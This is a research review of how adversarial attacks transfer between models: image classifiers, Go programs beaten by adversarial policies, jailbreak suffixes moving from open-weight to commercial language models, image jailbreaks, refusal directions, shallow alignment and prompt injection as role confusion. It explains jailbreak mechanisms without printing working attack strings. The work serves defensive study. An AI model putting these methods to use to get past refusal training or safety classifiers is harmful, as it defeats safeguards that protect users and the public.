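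Transfer was weaker between networks that had learned from different data. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Images altered to fool one network raised the other's error rate from about 2% to 5.9% in one direction and 8.2% in the other. Larger, more visible alterations raised the rates to 43% and 27%, whereas random noise of the same size left the error rate below 3%.

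Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate alteration for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single alteration that worked on most pictures, which is the image equivalent of a universal attack. They computed one for each of six well-known networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested it on 50,000 photographs they had not used to compute it. When tested on the networks they were made for, the alterations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the network.

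On the other five networks, the same alterations changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels. The rates were again highest between networks with similar designs. An alteration made for either VGG-16 or VGG-19, which are 16-layer and 19-layer versions of one design, changed about 73% of labels on the other. The alteration made for ResNet-152 changed 45.5% to 50.5% of labels on the other networks. These rates count any change of label as a success. Attacking refusal training is harder, because the model must give a harmful answer and not just a different one.

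Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They retrained one network on photographs to which they had added universal alterations from a pool of ten, then computed a new alteration for the retrained network. The new alteration still changed the labels of 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7% before retraining.

### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

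Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of their linearity. If a network's output changes roughly in proportion to each pixel, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that linearity also explained why one altered picture can fool networks with different designs and training data.

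The best-known alternative comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who argue that different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

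E[y · f(x)] > 0

A feature is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker makes the worst alteration δ from some permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse it in this way. The shape of a cat's ears is probably a robust feature, while a texture too faint for people to see might be a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

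To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs.

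A little of that accuracy may have come from robust features that the alterations also shifted. A stricter version of the experiment rules this out by giving each class its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, become "cats". A network that relied on what people can see would label an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat". The new network still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people can't see.

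They tested the link to transfer by training networks of five designs on relabelled pictures of this kind. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. The explanation predicts this pattern, although five designs are a small sample.

A made-up example shows how shared features lead to transfer. Suppose networks A and B each compute a score for a picture, and a positive score means "dog":

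score from A = r + 2s + 2a

score from B = r + 2s + 2b

Here r is a robust feature, s is a fragile feature that both networks use, a is a fragile feature that only A uses, and b is one that only B uses. For an ordinary picture of a dog, every feature equals 1 and both scores are 5. Changing s to −2 lowers both scores to −1, so both networks misclassify the picture. Changing a to −2 instead lowers A's score to −1 but leaves B's at 5.

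An attacker who searches on network A alone has no reason to prefer a weakness that A shares with network B to one that only A has, so transfer to B is a matter of luck. An attacker who searches on both networks together can fool them by exploiting the shared weakness alone, instead of a separate weakness in each. Searching on several networks at once should therefore favour shared weaknesses, as long as the attacker can make only limited changes.

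Attackers can also avoid transfer on purpose. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, a 2020 paper on selective attacks, used four image classifiers with the same architecture and training data. For each of 25 pictures, an attacker could fool any chosen group of the four and leave the others unaffected. The paper suggests that such classifiers may rely on very different features. But they could still share many features, because the attacker in the example above can spare B by changing a.

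Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. They cite a researcher who built adversarial examples that did not transfer, and found that a network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. This result also supports their account of transfer. A later paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. If so, it may be hard to remove non-robust features without damaging robust ones.

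The usual remedy is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for the permitted alteration of each training picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. This tends to reduce the network's reliance on non-robust features, but the developer must first decide which alterations to permit. A limit on how much each pixel can change is a natural choice for pictures. Language has no equally natural limit, because someone can completely reword a harmful request without changing its meaning.

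### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers make plenty of ordinary mistakes, but the best Go programs play far better than any person. That makes them a good test of whether a much more capable system is also much harder to fool. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers.

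The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. When KataGo used the hand-written rule, this adversary won all 1,048 games against it without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, a setting well beyond human strength. Against KataGo without the rule, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings and 72% at ten million visits.

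The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, so it wins by exploiting something specific to KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

When Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary against programs it had never played, it beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Even these low rates are striking because the adversary loses to amateurs, while ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Human experts who learned the same ring strategy did much better, consistently beating several superhuman programs without computer assistance.

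The strategy therefore transferred much better than the program that discovered it. A person can adapt the strategy's details to a new opponent, while the program had learned its moves only against KataGo. The same may be true of jailbreaks, so a test that copies the exact text of an attack to another model could show almost no transfer even if the idea behind the text would help an attacker a lot.

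### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could protect Go AIs from adversarial attacks. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard.

KataGo's developer had already introduced one of the defences. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions that contained the ring strategy. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against it.

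For another defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. They also tried a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it bad at judging large ring-shaped groups, so they trained a new program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

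All three defended programs lost to new adversaries:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's search (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions (December 2023 version) | new strategy based on sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions (December 2023 version) | new variant of the ring strategy | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known positions (May 2024 version) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
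| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues also report win rates of 92% against the program trained on known positions and 90% against the one from the nine rounds, but they don't give the search settings there. These settings matter a lot, since after nine rounds of training KataGo lost 81% of games to the separately trained adversary at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More search gave it no real protection against the final adversary from the nine rounds.

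The vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which nobody had retrained to beat it. So the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which these programs learn by playing against themselves. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions it misjudges. In this explanation, as in the one for image classifiers, systems with different designs share a weakness because of what they learn from.

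The attackers' advantage is smaller in computing power than in win rates. The final adversary took 26% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked, and the separately trained one took less than 5%. But the defender's total includes the computing power used to teach it to play Go. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Defending against an attack that the developer already knows therefore takes little computing power, and the difficulty is finding enough different attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues think that a fully robust Go program may still be possible if researchers can find attacks with less computing power.

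The defences failed in Go even though a Go program should be easier to defend than a language model. Attackers can make only legal moves, while a language model has to accept almost any text. The score determines who won, so the results don't depend on an automated judge deciding whether an answer was harmful. Making a Go program robust also doesn't have to make it less useful, because its only purpose is to play well against every opponent, whereas developers of language models have to avoid over-refusal. It would therefore be unwise to assume that greater capability, or training against known jailbreaks, will be enough to make refusal robust.

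However, a Go program has to keep playing even in a position it evaluates badly, while a language model can refuse to answer. Tseng and colleagues attacked a fixed copy of the program with unlimited queries, whereas a company can watch for suspicious accounts and change its model during an attack. KataGo also loses because it misevaluates the position, but a jailbroken language model may interpret the request correctly and give the competent answer its developer wanted to prevent. We therefore can't use the Go results to estimate how often an attack on refusal will succeed.

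### The first large demonstration on language models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave the first large demonstration of transfer between language models. They ran an automated search on open-weight models for strings of text that made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The main source models were Vicuna models with about 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and some runs also used Guanaco models. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see.

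Strings found on small open-weight models worked on 87.9% of the tested requests for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM 2, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2. The results are strong evidence that these attacks can transfer to other models, but not to all of them.

The highest rates also overstate how well a single string transfers, because the paper's "ensemble" scoring counts a request as broken if any one of several prompts works on it. If four strings each work on 40% of requests, independently of one another, 87% of requests will count as broken, although none of the strings is universal by any of the usual thresholds. Ensemble scoring is still a reasonable way to measure the danger from an attacker who can try several strings.

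Vicuna's training may help explain the pattern. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's models. If imitation also passes on some of the original's weaknesses, an attack found on Vicuna should transfer especially well to GPT-3.5. The figures fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the commercial models also differed in their training and possibly in their filters. Models could also share an internal mechanism, such as the refusal direction (a direction in a model's activations that influences refusal), without having learned from each other's answers.

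### Attacks that failed to transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search on the same source models and tested the resulting strings on 13 open-weight models. Some strings transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but many models resisted them. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in harmful answers was zero.

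Meade and colleagues subtracted each model's success rate without the string from its rate with the string, and counted any negative result as zero. An average of zero therefore means that none of the strings increased harmful answers on those models. But the test used only 25 harmful requests, so each extra success adds four percentage points.

The models that resisted best had learned safety from preference judgements, which is called preference optimisation. Six of the 13 models were trained this way. Models that had learned refusal only by fine-tuning on examples were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues demonstrated the difference by fine-tuning a basic Llama 2 model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy seemed almost as safe as the original on plain harmful requests, giving harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average across five benchmarks, while the original gave none. But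 the search found strings that worked on the copy within its first few steps, while the original took much longer and was harder to break.

This shows that a model can copy another model's refusals without copying its robustness. But preference optimisation can't be enough by itself to prevent transfer, because GPT-3.5 was also trained that way, and Meade and colleagues reproduced Zou and colleagues' finding that the strings transfer to it. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4. They are cautious about both results, since OpenAI could have changed the models or their filters after Zou and colleagues' paper appeared in 2023.

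Meade and colleagues also searched for strings on the preference-trained models themselves and again found no consistent transfer. Strings found on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model did not work reliably on the 13-billion-weight version, or vice versa. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the strings barely worked on the models they came from. Strings made for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of four percentage points. We can't learn much from such weak strings about whether a successful one would transfer. The searches also stopped after 24 hours, and a longer search or a better method might have found stronger strings.

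The more convincing result is that strings from Vicuna and Guanaco failed on the preference-trained models. Meade and colleagues claim only that this method doesn't reliably find a transferable string for those models, not that none exists.

They also found that strings can be close to universal without being transferable. A string that broke a model trained by fine-tuning usually worked on new harmful requests too, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not used.

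### Images that break one model at a time

The clearest failure to transfer comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. Developers usually build them by training a small network to connect an existing image network to an existing language model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open-weight models of this type.

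Researchers searched for images that would make a model give harmful and helpful answers to many different requests. They found such images for every model they attacked, and the images worked across a wide range of requests. But an image made for one model had little or no effect on any other, even if the two models shared an image network or a language model. Searching on eight models at once didn't help, because each resulting image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

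Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nearly identical models to find the point at which transfer would begin. They trained four models from the same starting weights, one on a basic dataset and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model.

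More training on the same data gradually removed most of the effect. When an image made for a model after one pass through its training data was tested on later versions of that model, the score fell from about 87.5% to 40% after three passes, not far above the 30% reached without an attack.

Transfer became strong only when the search used eight models that all closely resembled the target. Even then, one target resisted, and its builders had trained the connecting network alone before training it with the language model. The other models' builders had trained both together from the start. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes image information to its language model.

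Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token string from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. A search on eight models might therefore find an image that exploits a different weakness in each, rather than a weakness they share. Consistent with this, breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

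The universal alterations that transferred between image classifiers also came from an enormous range of possibilities, so the number of possibilities can't fully explain why the images made by Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer. But the alterations had to be nearly invisible, which ruled out most possibilities, while Schaeffer and colleagues let each pixel take any value. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might have produced images that transfer, and they don't claim that such images can't exist.

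Their study is also less informative about refusal than the text experiments, because building a vision-language model can accidentally remove some of the language model's safety training, and many of these models gave some harmful answers without an attack. The results are good evidence about when an attack on one network carries over to another, but weak evidence about whether careful refusal training would stop it.

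### What explains the disagreement

The success rates in the three studies of language models can't be compared directly because the studies used different methods. Zou and colleagues tried text strings on commercial models and checked the answers by matching text, a method that Meade and colleagues call "brittle". Meade and colleagues tried text strings on open-weight models, used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge whether answers were harmful, and subtracted the success rate without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues used images and had Claude 3 Opus grade whether answers were both harmful and helpful.

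Scoring explains only part of the disagreement. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, so the original result was not just a measurement error. The choice of target model matters more, since GPT-3.5 may have been especially vulnerable to attacks found on a model that imitated ChatGPT, whereas the preference-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models were unusually resistant to attacks found on that same model.

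In several of these experiments, attacks seemed to transfer better between similar models. Similarity helped between image classifiers of related designs and was almost essential for the image attacks on vision-language models. But it isn't a reliable guide, because strings failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, and nobody has a measure of similarity that predicts transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues say they lack a mathematical definition of "highly similar". An attacker who knows little about a commercial model's training therefore can't tell which open-weight model would be the best substitute.

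### Claims about current frontier systems

More recent public claims about transfer from small models to frontier systems are harder to assess. In CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026), Matt Fredrikson, an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how jailbreaks found on small open-weight models transferred directly to frontier systems, according to the episode description. The description doesn't name the models or give a date or success rate.

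Fredrikson co-authored the 2023 study with Zou, so he may well be describing those results rather than a new experiment. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Gray Swan AI, which runs competitions where more than 15,000 people have tried to break AI systems for prize money. He therefore has unusually broad experience of jailbreaks, but also a commercial interest in demand for this kind of testing. His account makes it more plausible that transfer matters in practice, but it doesn't measure how often transfer works on 2026 models.

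The 2023 success rates are a poor substitute for such a measurement, because developers have since had years to train against strings of that kind and many commercial products now have classifiers around the model. A search on an open-weight model alone isn't designed to find text that also gets past those classifiers. But the Go experiments suggest that testing only unchanged copies of an attack can miss much of the danger. A small model could still show attackers which ideas are worth adapting, even if none of the text found on it works on a frontier system.

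## Evidence from model internals on why one input works on many requests and models

Success rates show how often an attack carries over to other requests and models, but not why. With an open-weight model, researchers can look at what the attack changes inside the network, then make a similar change directly and see whether the model stops refusing.

### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token. A list of the same length can describe a direction, just as two numbers can describe a direction on a map. To score an activation along a direction, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

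Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls whether a model refuses. They calculated it by subtracting one average from another:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be their difference, (3, 0). Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. They repeated the calculation at every layer and several token positions between the end of the request and the start of the answer, then kept the direction that had the most effect on refusal without changing much else.

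A model's average activations will differ in some way between any two groups of prompts, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model uses it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore edited the activations of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction of the difference made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

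If one direction controls refusal on every topic, an input that lowers a model's score along that direction could stop it from refusing many different requests. Arditi and colleagues found a string that seemed to work this way on a small Qwen model. With the string attached, harmful requests scored about as low as harmless ones, while a random string of the same length left the scores high. The parts of the network that contributed most to the score shifted their attention from the request to the string. The analysis covers only one string and one model, so it shows that this mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

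The title's "single direction" is also a little too strong. With the direction erased, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 4.4% with its usual one. The system prompt made almost no difference on Qwen 72B. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

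### Which strings transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal direction helps explain why some attack strings transfer and others don't. These are short nonsense strings, like those that Zou and colleagues attached to harmful requests in 2023. The four target models were Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

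For each model, Ball and colleagues generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 strings. They tested each string on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 trials per model. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time in a validation test. Some requests were vulnerable to many strings. Some strings worked on many requests, and some failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

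Ball and colleagues measured three quantities for each trial. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the request, and a′ the activation after adding the string:

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, the request's score along the refusal direction before anyone adds a string.
- Push is a · v − a′ · v, the amount by which the string lowers that score.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change from a to a′ in all directions perpendicular to v.

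The score after adding the string is therefore the refusal connectivity minus the push. Suppose that four requests start with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 9 on both model A and model B, and that each model refuses any request scoring at least 4.5. A string lowers every score by 3 on model A and by 2.4 on model B.

| Starting score | Score on model A | Result on A | Score on model B | Result on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
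| 5 | 2 | answers | 2.6 | answers |
| 6 | 3 | answers | 3.6 | answers |
| 7 | 4 | answers | 4.6 | refuses |
| 9 | 6 | refuses | 6.6 | refuses |

The string gets model A to comply with three requests and model B with two. If a universal attack must succeed on at least 75% of requests, the string is universal on A but not on B, although its push is only a fifth smaller on B. A small difference between models can therefore look like a failure to transfer if a study reports only whether the attack met a threshold.

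Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, so Ball and colleagues estimated how each quantity changes the odds of success. They used mixed-effects logistic regressions, which account for some requests being easier to unlock and some strings being stronger than others. The table shows how much the log odds of success change when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. "Alone" means the regression used only that quantity, and "joint" means it used all three and their interactions. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

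| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

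Push has a large effect on every model. On Qwen, its coefficient is 2.59, so increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 13. That would raise a 5% chance of success to 41%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 5% chance to only 16%.

High refusal connectivity makes a request harder to unlock, but on Qwen and Llama 2 this appears only in the joint regression. Judging from the definitions, a request with high connectivity starts with a higher score and has further to fall, so strings may push it further, and this larger push may hide the effect of the higher starting score. The joint regression accounts for this by comparing requests that received the same push.

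Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. By itself it is associated with more success on all four models, but in the joint regression its coefficient is negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Strings that push hard probably also change the activation in other ways, so when the regression leaves push out, the coefficient on orthogonal shift may partly reflect the effect of push.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether a string works better on requests that resemble the one it was made for. When they measured similarity in meaning using the model's own activations, the coefficients were 0.65 for Qwen, 0.06 for Vicuna, 0.62 for Llama 2 and 0.27 for Llama 3.2. A separate model for comparing sentences gave lower coefficients, from 0.04 to 0.23. Similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variation in success. We would expect such a weak effect if the strings act mostly on refusal rather than on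 the topic of the request.

The three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, the model whose requests were hardest to unlock. The regressions cover all 100 requests, including some that Vicuna answers without any string, so some of Vicuna's recorded transfers may not have been caused by the attack.

Ball and colleagues studied transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Strings found on Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2. In the joint regression for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push had a coefficient of 1.34, refusal connectivity −1.26 and orthogonal shift 0.53. None of the three had a significant effect in the other direction, probably because so few attempts succeeded.

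A search on a model that is hard to break may keep only strings with a strong effect, which would be more than enough to break a weaker model. But Qwen was also the easiest model to attack with strings found on the model itself, so strings found on almost any model might work well on it. Testing the strings from the harder model and the strings from Qwen on a third model would help separate these explanations.

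### More than one direction

Averaging activations gives only one direction per layer and position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model they found "concept cones". A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative, and any direction in the cone can turn refusal on or off.

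Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested, although success varied more between mixtures as the number of directions increased. Larger Qwen models supported more directions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models' activations have more dimensions, which leaves room for more distinct directions.

Different directions could still influence refusal through the same process. Even when two directions are perpendicular, erasing one can weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other's presence unchanged in every layer, and they found several that met this stricter test. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together made the model answer more requests it would otherwise refuse, and erasing four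 or more worked better than erasing the original refusal direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing any one of the independent directions they identified made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, though each successive direction gave a lower success rate. The directions are therefore not complete backups for one another, and having more of them may give an attacker more ways in. They also showed that text alone could suppress one of these directions, using strings that succeeded 36% of the time. They caution that they searched for every direction using the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that are more distinct.

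In the results on strings, orthogonal shift may include some of the attack's effect on refusal, because a change perpendicular to the original refusal direction could still run along another direction that controls refusal. That could be one reason why orthogonal shift's coefficient varies so much between models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and cases where a model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing more of what it should refuse and refusing harmless requests. The paper attributes this to internal features that all the refusals share, plus others specific to each kind.

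Refusal directions can also transfer across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction from English prompts worked in all the languages tested, including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. But the directions from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model's safety training was weak, had no measurable effect in any language. An attack on the shared mechanism may therefore carry over to other languages, but there is little of that mechanism to find in a language where the model rarely refuses.

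Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research and studies safety across languages. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If so, refusal can fail even when the model recognises harm, and a detector that reads activations may still catch the request.

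### Refusals that depend on their first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow alignment. If a model begins with "I cannot", the rest of a refusal follows naturally, so training puts little pressure on what the model would write after a harmful beginning.

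"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Starting its answers with a standard refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The paper also compares the trained chat models of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. Each model's two versions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

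Shallow alignment could explain universality, because most refusals start the same way whatever the request is about. Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An input that made such openings unlikely could therefore get the model to comply with many different requests. It could also work on another model that relies on similar openings, even if that model had learned them separately.

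To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat to return to refusing after a harmful beginning. They then compared it with the original under three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with five harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attack strings, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
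| Attack strings, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training only slightly reduced general usefulness, with the model's win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results are strong evidence that shallow alignment is a cause of the weakness to harmful beginnings. The evidence is weaker for attack strings, because they still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. Also, the usual search for strings targets only the first words of the answer, and a search designed for the deeper training might work better.

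Shallow alignment is also not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training models in stages with a standard form of preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100 of harmful answers, the average strength with which the models suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer continues. Training may therefore be able to use information already in the activations instead of teaching the model to recognise harm from scratch.

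Shallow alignment and the refusal direction may be two descriptions of the same process. Researchers measure the refusal direction just before the model chooses the first word of its answer. A string that lowers the refusal score at that point would also make "I cannot" less likely. Measuring push on Qi and colleagues' retrained model would show whether the strings that still work do so by lowering the same score.

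### Models that represent text in similar ways

Attacks may also transfer because two models process text in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 10,329 attack prompts, made by combining 33 known attacks with 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each prompt.

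The measure compares two models' activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. It finds the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations, then divides the number of neighbour links that the models share by the total number found in either. For example, if a prompt's nearest neighbours were A, B, C and D in one model and C, D, E and F in the other, the models would share two of six links for that prompt, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

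For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well an attack's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The prediction was never weak for highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. Good prediction doesn't imply a high success rate, since strength on one model could perfectly predict which attacks work on another even if few do.

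Something else could also cause both similarity and transfer, which would explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike by training three of them to imitate a model from another family, using only its answers to harmless requests. One pair's similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated.

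This makes it more plausible that Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT helped attacks found on Vicuna transfer to GPT-3.5. But imitation could also have changed other things that matter, including how each model begins its answers, so similar activations may be only part of the reason for the increase.

Shared training data is another possible cause, but it is hard to separate from similar activations because it may produce them. Imitation within the Llama family had almost no effect on similarity. Angell and colleagues expected this because smaller models in a family often learn from a larger one or from the same data, which leaves less to gain from imitation. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point share even more, and *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the activations of Llama 2 7B chat predict with roughly 75% accuracy or better whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned copy. These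 results are consistent with shared data causing shared weaknesses, but neither study varied the data alone.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, study attacks written in ordinary language. A chat model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers that show whether each part comes from the developer, the user, an outside source such as a web page, or the model's own reasoning. Models are supposed to trust these sources to different degrees. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the source mainly by how the text sounds, and call this role confusion.

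Researchers trained a simple detector on activations, using identical web text inside different markers so that the detector could learn only the effect of the markers. In a conversation, the detector gave passages of the model's reasoning an average reasoning score of 85%, whether the markers were correct or attributed everything to the user. On four open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, text that sounded like a user still got a user score of 76% to 88% when the markers labeled it as coming from an outside tool.

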